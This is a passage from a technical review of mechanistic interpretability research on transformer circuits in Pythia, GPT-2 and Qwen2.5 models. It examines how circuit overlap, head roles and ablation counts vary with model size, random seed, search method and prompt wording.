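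Circuits overlap less in larger models, but the overlap is higher relative to chance. It is about 27 times the chance level in Pythia-1.4B, compared with about four times in Pythia-70M. ACDC keeps a much smaller share of a large model's edges, so there is less overlap by chance.

### Different edges can do the same copying

Despite these differences, a circuit found with one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band. The ratio of the two accuracies stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model, even Pythia-1.4B, where only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches of a band.

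Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether edges found with only one kind of word are specialised for it. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that only one condition had produced, and measured the gain in accuracy on each kind of word. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on the kind of word they came from and by 0.73 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. In Pythia-70M, the gains were much smaller, and the gain on other kinds of word was 81% of the gain on the original kind.

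A small advantage for the original words remained in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers replaced ablated activity with zeros, and they suggest that their usual ablation method caused it. That is possible, but the circuits in models from 410M up barely worked with zeros, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

Keeping only the edges that appear in every condition is a poor way to find the mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those shared by at least three recovered nearly all of it.

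The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' edges. A circuit that works on easy inputs may lack edges that harder inputs need.

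They also swapped internal activity at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70M parameters, the answer followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the tests above, because in most models the swap worked best at or near the last layer. Activity there already encodes the predicted word, so swapping it should change the answer however the model arrived at it.

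### Counting only the edges that the search selected

These results come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation is looser and keeps every outgoing edge of a head in the circuit. If a search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the other 49 also carry normal activity under source-level evaluation.

The effect of source-level evaluation grows with model size. For the edges common to all five conditions, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, making an incomplete set of edges look nearly sufficient in the larger model. Someone who used it to compare sizes could wrongly conclude that a circuit stays equally faithful as models grow, when the selected edges account for less and less of the performance.

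### Would these tests notice a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten very small transformers on a task with two rules, copying and recall. The first token of the prompt set which rule applied. For copying, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. For recall, it had to ignore the earlier text and give a memorised partner for the last word. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that, above the first layer, copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLPs.

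The researchers used the same procedure on these six models as on the Pythia models. Similarity was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish mechanisms as different as copying with heads and recalling with MLPs, but it might miss a subtler difference, such as two ways of using the same induction heads.

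Another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Edges found with one band of nouns were 94–99% as beneficial on the other bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. The advantage for the original nouns was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M, where it was about two percentage points.

Two circuits with different edges can therefore carry out the same algorithm. However, the transfer test that showed this can't be run between models of different sizes, because they have no edges in common.

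### Changing how the search works

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their search settings fixed within each model. Other researchers varied the settings and found less agreement between circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for greater-than comparison in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits all came from the same small part of the model. But only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

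*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the goal of the circuit search, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and several other choices. The resulting circuits resembled one another more than random circuits of the same size did, but their functions agreed hardly more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The functional differences were largest among the smallest circuits, so some of these may have been too small to work well. In the Pythia study, every copying circuit in models above 70M parameters recovered at least 80% of its model's accuracy. That could explain the conflict between the two studies, but it is still unwise to compare a circuit found by one method in a small model with a circuit found by another method in a large one.

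Some of the variation is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined EAP-IG, the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every blend of the corrupted and clean sentences. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each gradient by how much the edge's activity changed at that step. When they drew new prompts from the same template, the circuits found with their method overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. They tested this on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

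### Training the same design again

All of this variation arises within a single trained model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how much variation a new seed adds by training GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting weights. They trained 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small.

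Head numbers don't correspond between copies, so they looked for the best match by attention pattern:

1. Run a head from one copy and a head from the same layer of another copy on 100 prompts, and record where each attends.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two patterns on each prompt, which is 1 if they are identical, and average it over the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the second copy, and keep the highest average.
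4. Do the same with all the other copies, and average the results.

As a formula, the stability of head h in one of N copies is

stability(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) × sum over the other copies of [highest average similarity between h and any head in the same layer].

If a head's best match is 0.9 in one copy and 0.6 in another, its stability over those two is 0.75.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the eight- and twelve-layer designs, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up. The induction and S-inhibition heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small are in the same range. Those heads may still be easy to find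 in another copy, since a layer with low average stability can contain a few very stable heads.

The way the score works may also explain some of the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another within a single model, while those in middle layers are more distinctive. A head in an early layer can therefore have a close match even if the other copy has no true counterpart. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly, but the dip remained.

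Stability also depended on weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks a model's weights slightly during training. Bali and colleagues trained a second set of models of each design with AdamW, a version of their usual optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the other updates. These models predicted text about as well as the first set, but the heads were clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models. Models of the same size can therefore perform similarly but differ greatly in how stable their heads are.

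The effect of depth is most reliable between two and eight layers, because those models were trained on the same data. The copies of GPT-2 small were trained on different text, with 9 billion tokens instead of 2 billion, and there were only five copies of each version. The score measures only where heads attend, not what they output. The residual stream was more similar between copies than the attention patterns were, but the researchers measured it differently, so the two are hard to compare directly.

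In ten training runs of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues again looked for the smallest set of heads that could switch the IOI answer. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads. The most effective single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another.

All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. The additional runs also saw the training text in a different order, so the starting weights may not be the only cause of the differences between their circuits. Without information on what each head does, it's unclear whether the runs use different algorithms or the same algorithm with different numbers of heads.

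### Rewording the task

A model may also use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. They found a similar dependence on templates for IOI and greater-than comparison, and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that a task may have no single circuit. But low overlap alone can't establish that the computation differs, as the copying experiments show.

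*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the signals between heads, using a method called ACC++ that traces one prompt at a time. When a head attends strongly to a token, ACC++ splits the cause of that attention into separate signals from earlier components, then removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent those signals gives a circuit for that prompt.

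One study traced IOI prompts in 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no obvious difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. These two models have the same number of layers and heads, so model size can't explain the contrast.

In GPT-2 small, name-mover head 9.9 is active in both groups of prompts but receives different signals. If "Mary" is the second name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store", four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the prompt's final "to", and this match causes head 9.9 to attend to "Mary". If "Mary" comes first, the signals are more general marks of a repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco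 and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

Part of the difference that Franco and colleagues attribute to two mechanisms may come from a single mechanism in two states. The combined signals that head 9.9 receives at "to" point in roughly opposite directions in the two groups. Merullo and colleagues had found a signal in GPT-2 small whose sign depends on whether the model should avoid the first or the second name. A mechanism that uses such a signal would look different for each order of the names even though it follows the same rule. This wouldn't explain the marks on "Mary" itself, which appear only when "Mary" comes second.

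In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the task more drastically. Like Wang and colleagues, they added sentences that repeat the correct name, such as "Mary was happy". GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" higher, with a logit difference of 2.12 after one extra mention and 1.23 after two.

The original 26-head circuit did even better than the whole model, at 2.72 and 3.17, because of a side effect of the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds the heads that detect repetition, so the ablation had removed the information that "Mary" was repeated too. The circuit could then suppress only "John", which happened to give the right answer. If Nainani and colleagues had looked only at the circuit's performance, they would have concluded that it explained how the model handles the new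 prompts.

The researchers then restored the missing paths from the extra mentions of "Mary". This added 10 edges to the original 110 for one extra mention and 20 for two, but no new heads. The larger circuits gave logit differences of 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the model's own. Some reuse was inevitable because they started from the original circuit, but they also used path patching on every head in the model. They found the same name-mover and S-inhibition heads and no important new ones.

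These findings are consistent with each other if a model uses the same heads in the same roles when the wording changes, but the signals passed between those heads differ. A comparison between sizes should therefore use the same mix of wordings for every model, and ideally report results for each wording separately.

### Which findings about size are larger than this variation?

The clearest case is the development of previous-token heads. Comparing seeds of several Pythia sizes, Trott found that attention to the preceding token tended to appear earlier, rise faster and reach a higher peak in larger models. But the effect of size is modest, since a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention.

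Variation between random seeds is less of a concern for findings that two sizes are alike than for findings that they differ. Tigges and colleagues found the main IOI roles in five Pythia models that differed in both size and initial random weights. If those roles depended heavily on the seed, they would be unlikely to appear in all five. The same reasoning applies to induction heads and successor heads, which appear at many sizes.

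*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* compared the internal directions that control the IOI answer in GPT-2 and three other models. The correlation between the best-matching directions ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 across the 15 pairs of models, and every pair exceeded the average for shuffled prompts. The models are therefore more alike than chance would make them. But no pair consisted of two training runs of the same size, so it's still unknown whether two separately trained copies of GPT-2 small would be more alike than GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large.

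Several reported differences between sizes have no such comparison behind them:

| Reported difference | Models | A check at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads lower "Mary" in the smaller model and "John" in the larger | GPT-2 small and medium | See which name these heads lower in retrained copies of both |
| The smallest model's IOI circuit has no duplicate-token heads | Pythia-160M and larger models | Look for these heads in the nine further runs of Pythia-160M |
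| The syllogism mechanism is erratic in the smaller model and clear in the larger | Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | Repeat the test on further runs of both |
| Larger models keep more of the same circuit nodes during training | Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B | Measure the spread between seeds, and the overlap expected by chance |

The evidence that induction heads matter less for few-shot learning in larger models is somewhat stronger. Yin and Steinhardt observed the trend across 12 separately trained models, so one unusual seed couldn't have produced it, though they didn't measure how much the effect varies between seeds.

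The number of heads in a circuit is the hardest feature to attribute to model size. If one model needs two heads to carry the IOI answer and a larger one needs four, the difference may not be due to size, because both numbers are within the range that He and colleagues found across ten runs of Pythia-160M.

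## Do larger models use more heads for each role?

Pythia models with more heads per layer seem to use more heads for each role, but there is little evidence that extra parameters alone have this effect. Tigges and colleagues make the stronger claim that as models grow, more heads perform the same roles, and individual heads don't necessarily become more specialised. Their evidence is the total number of nodes in each circuit, which doesn't show how many heads perform each role.

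### Larger Pythia models have larger circuits

For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuit over all its checkpoints, then correlated these averages with model size.

| Task | Correlation with model size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than comparison | 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
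| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Pronouns | 0.60 | −0.41 to 0.95 |

(The intervals come from the standard approximation for a correlation based on six points.)

The circuits cover six models, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for greater-than comparison does. The four correlations aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same six models. Pythia-2.8B alone accounts for about 63% of the variation in parameter count, so each result may depend heavily on that model.

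A larger model may also have a larger circuit because it has more nodes to choose from. The six models have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 nodes (heads and MLPs). If every circuit contained 10% of its model's nodes, the correlation between circuit size and parameter count would be 0.90, the same as the highest value in the table. With the logarithm of the parameter count, it would be 0.75. The correlations are therefore no higher than one would expect if each circuit contained a fixed share of its model's nodes.

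The averages have other problems. They include early checkpoints, when Tigges and colleagues say the circuits are generally not meaningful. For IOI, they also include Pythia-70M, which never learns the task and has the smallest circuit. The search for a circuit starts with a range of up to 5% of the model's edges, so the range includes more edges in larger models. Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

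Even a reliable rise in node count wouldn't show that each role had more heads. Nodes include MLPs, and Pythia-2.8B has 32 MLPs while Pythia-70M has 6. Any extra heads could also have new roles, or none that the tests detect. Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for several roles, but they rescaled each model's totals across its checkpoints, so the curves show when a role appears but not whether a larger model has more heads for it.

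### Copying circuits follow the model's layout

The literal-copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues help separate the effect of parameter count from that of layout, because Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads. The Pythia-410M circuit contains 4.4% of the model's 80,581 edges, or about 3,550.

| Model | Heads | Edges available | Share kept | Edges kept | Edges kept at one common threshold |
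|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 590 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 2,097 |

The number of edges kept doesn't rise steadily with parameter count. Pythia-1B has a smaller circuit than Pythia-160M, and Pythia-1.4B has a smaller one than Pythia-410M. But Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a different pruning threshold for each model, partly based on whether the circuit's size fell within the range they expected, so their expectations could explain some of the pattern.

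The last column avoids this problem by using a threshold of 0.00063 for every model. The circuits in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same number of layers and heads, have almost the same number of edges. So do those in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, which have similar numbers of edges available but differ sixfold in parameters. The number of edges in a circuit matches the model's layout much more closely than its parameter count.

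However, each figure in that column comes from a single circuit, and the search used fewer prompts for larger models (256 for the two smallest and 64 for Pythia-1.4B). Using the same threshold for every model also doesn't guarantee that their circuits are equally faithful.

For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the average circuit grew with parameter count, from 30 edges in Pythia-70M to 99, 133, 151 and then 386 in Pythia-1.4B. The middle three models had the same threshold, and Pythia-1B had slightly more edges than Pythia-410M despite having only an eighth as many available. The increase to 386 is harder to interpret because Pythia-1.4B had a lower threshold, which keeps more edges. The link between circuit size and layout may therefore be specific to copying, or to circuits that take up a large part of the model.

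### Counting the heads in each role

Bayat Makou and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on the number of heads per role. In an appendix, they classify every head in the five models by where it attends from the end of a copying prompt. They count a head as a previous-token head if it gives more than 20% of its attention to the preceding token. They label a head an induction head if it gives more than 15% to the earlier occurrence of the current token, but this is the behaviour of a duplicate-token head. In both cases, the pattern must also be clearly the head's strongest.

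They report the share of heads with each label, so multiplying each share by the model's total number of heads gives the counts below. The last two columns divide these counts by the number of heads per layer.

| Model | Heads per layer | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads | Previous-token heads, in layers' worth | Duplicate-token heads, in layers' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
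| Pythia-160M | 12 | 20 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 16 | 24 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 8 | 11 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 17 | 7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B both have eight heads per layer and the same number of previous-token heads, although Pythia-1B has about 14 times as many parameters. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B, the number of parameters more than triples while the layout stays the same, and both counts fall slightly. These comparisons don't support the idea that models have more heads in a role just because they have more parameters.

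The number of heads in each role roughly follows the number of heads per layer. In all five models, the number of previous-token heads is between one and two times the number of heads in a layer, and the number of duplicate-token heads is about half the number in a layer. One possible reason is that a role needs a certain total width. A model with more heads per layer has narrower heads relative to its residual stream, so it may need more of them for the same role.

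Five models are too few to establish this pattern, but Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B could test it. Both have 32 heads per layer, so each should have roughly 12 to 16 duplicate-token heads. If Pythia-6.9B had far more than Pythia-2.8B, parameter count would matter after all.

The labels are uncertain. Halving or doubling the cut-offs changed 7–35% of the labels, and labels from different sets of prompts agreed for 77–87% of heads. The counts also cover all the heads in a model, whether or not they contribute to copying.

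The published counts for induction heads proper are less complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 100 among the 1,088 heads of the five models, including 25 in Pythia-1.4B. Induction heads make up a smaller share of the heads in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model (6.5%), than in the other four models combined (10.7%). Without separate counts for those four, it is impossible to say whether the number of induction heads depends on layout.

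Most of the additional heads in larger models do something else on these prompts. Pythia-1.4B has 336 more heads than Pythia-70M, but only six more previous-token heads and four more duplicate-token heads. Another 241 of the additional heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Such heads often have little to do with the task, but here removing all their edges from the copying circuit lowered accuracy by 67 percentage points in Pythia-160M and by 19 in Pythia-410M. Removing the same number of random circuit edges lowered accuracy more in both models.

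Because of these heads, the total number of heads in a circuit is also a poor guide to the number in each role. The copying circuits contain about 41, 98, 215, 79 and 170 heads, in order of model size from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-410M's circuit has about five times as many heads as Pythia-70M's, but Pythia-410M as a whole has only about twice as many previous-token heads as Pythia-70M.

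No comparable counts exist for GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important IOI heads in both GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, but a list of fixed length can't show whether the number of important heads grew.

### How many heads must a model lose before it fails?

Venkatesh ranked the heads in three Pythia models, ablated them one after another, and counted how many ablations it took to reduce performance by 80%. A low count means the task depends on a few heads.

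| Task | Pythia-160M (144 heads) | Pythia-1.4B (384 heads) | Pythia-6.9B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Induction | No result | 22 | 28 |
| Facts that the model itself knows | 135 | 36 | 4 |
| Facts that all three models know | 135 | 50 | 93 |

(Pythia-160M has no result for induction because it failed the task on these prompts, although other researchers found working induction heads in it.)

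On IOI, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B depend on slightly fewer heads (2 and 3) than Pythia-160M (5). The strongest head accounts for about 37% of the logit difference in Pythia-160M, 57% in Pythia-1.4B and 46% in Pythia-6.9B. However, the differences in head count are small, and Venkatesh tested only one training run of each size. Using another measure, He and colleagues found differences at least as large between training runs of Pythia-160M.

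The models' preference for the right name was also unusually weak in Venkatesh's test. The average logit difference was 0.29 in Pythia-160M, 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.55 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 4.00 in Pythia-1B on Xu's IOI prompts. An 80% loss is therefore a drop of only 0.23 to 0.44. A few heads could cause a drop that small even if many others contribute to a strong preference on easier prompts.

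On induction, the count rises from 22 of 384 heads (5.7%) in the smaller model to 28 of 1,024 (2.7%) in the larger one. These counts aren't comparable with those for IOI, because an 80% drop on induction means raising the loss on the right token by about 4.5 nats or more. Venkatesh also seems to have ranked the induction heads by attention, and a head that attends to the right place may contribute little. If so, some of the 22 and 28 heads could be counted only because of how they were ranked.

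The factual-recall test uses prompts such as "The capital of France is". Of 493 facts, Pythia-160M completed 91 correctly, Pythia-1.4B 265 and Pythia-6.9B 357, with 84 completed correctly by all three. Strangely, Pythia-160M reached 80% damage only after losing 135 of its 144 heads, or 94%, which is too many to call a circuit. It must therefore have kept more than a fifth of its accuracy with only ten heads left, perhaps because its MLPs could complete many of the prompts from the last word or two.

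In Pythia-6.9B, the number of ablations needed depends heavily on which facts are tested. Four were enough for the 357 facts the model could recall, but the 84 shared facts required 93. Venkatesh attributes the difference to difficulty, because the shared facts are easier and the model may have more ways to recall them.

That explanation is plausible, but another result doesn't fit it. Ablating layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B caused 100% damage on the model's own facts, while no single layer caused more than 30% damage on the shared ones. The 84 shared facts are by definition among the model's own 357, so if ablating layer 16 makes the model fail on all 357, it must also fail on the 84. Both results can be right only if Venkatesh scored the two sets differently or tested different samples from them, so the contrast between 4 and 93 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

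### Counting heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh ran the same tests on three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. IOI took one ablation in each model, while induction took two, six and six, in order of size. For factual recall, the table of results also gives one ablation in each model, but the text gives eight for the smallest. Venkatesh concludes from these results that the type of attention is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is.

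In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values, and the values determine what the head copies. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Removing the shared values disrupts every head in the group. Venkatesh argues that this sharing creates a bottleneck that Pythia doesn't have.

Sharing values among heads also makes the counts hard to compare. The paper numbers the heads individually but explains the results by their shared values, so it is unclear whether each ablation in Qwen2.5 affects one head or a whole group. If each ablation removes the values of a whole group, the 2, 6 and 6 ablations for induction affect 14, 36 and 42 heads. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B needed 22 and 28, so Qwen2.5's advantage would largely disappear. On IOI, one ablation would affect six or seven heads, more than any of the Pythia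 models needed. On factual recall, Qwen2.5 would still look more concentrated in most comparisons.

Another doubt is whether the critical heads are specific to these tasks. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer. Ablating it can disrupt every later layer, so the head may be necessary for processing text in general. Venkatesh found that ablating random heads in the middle layers did no harm on IOI, but that doesn't rule out a general role for the first-layer head. A better control would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text without that head.

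Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require matched models trained with and without them. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. For Pythia, the comparison suggests only that attention design could affect these counts as much as size does.

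### Why the counts can move in different directions

Circuit size, the number of heads in each role, and the number of ablations a model can withstand are different quantities. As a made-up example, suppose a smaller and a larger model each have four name-mover heads, and in each model those four heads together produce a logit difference of 3.0.

| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
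|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the name movers | 0.75 each | 2.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Other heads in the circuit | 4 | 6 |
| MLPs in the circuit | 6 | 20 |
| Circuit size, in nodes | 14 | 30 |
| Number of name movers | 4 | 4 |
| Name movers to remove for 80% damage | 4 | 1 |

An 80% loss is a loss of 2.4 out of 3.0. In the smaller model, removing three name movers takes away only 2.25, so the fourth must be removed too. In the larger model, removing the strongest name mover is enough. The larger model's circuit is more than twice the size and has the same number of name movers, but the model depends on fewer of them.

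In real models, other heads may compensate for ablated ones, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Counting how many heads must be ablated to eliminate the correct answer would then greatly overstate how many normally produce it. A circuit can also rely on very few heads at one step. If a single S-inhibition head directed every name mover, removing it could cause most of the drop in performance regardless of how many name movers the model had.

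The Pythia findings are therefore compatible. Larger models can have larger circuits, as Tigges and colleagues found, without having more heads in each role or needing more ablations before they fail on IOI.

Researchers could compare roles more directly by calculating an effective number of heads:

effective number = (sum of the heads' absolute effects)² / (sum of their squared effects).

Four equal heads give a value of 4, while the uneven heads of the larger model in the example give about 1.4. Weak heads barely change this value, so it depends much less on the researcher's cut-off than a simple count does. Path patching already provides the effects used in the formula. Calculating the value for several seeds each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would show whether extra parameters spread a role over more heads when the layout stays the same.
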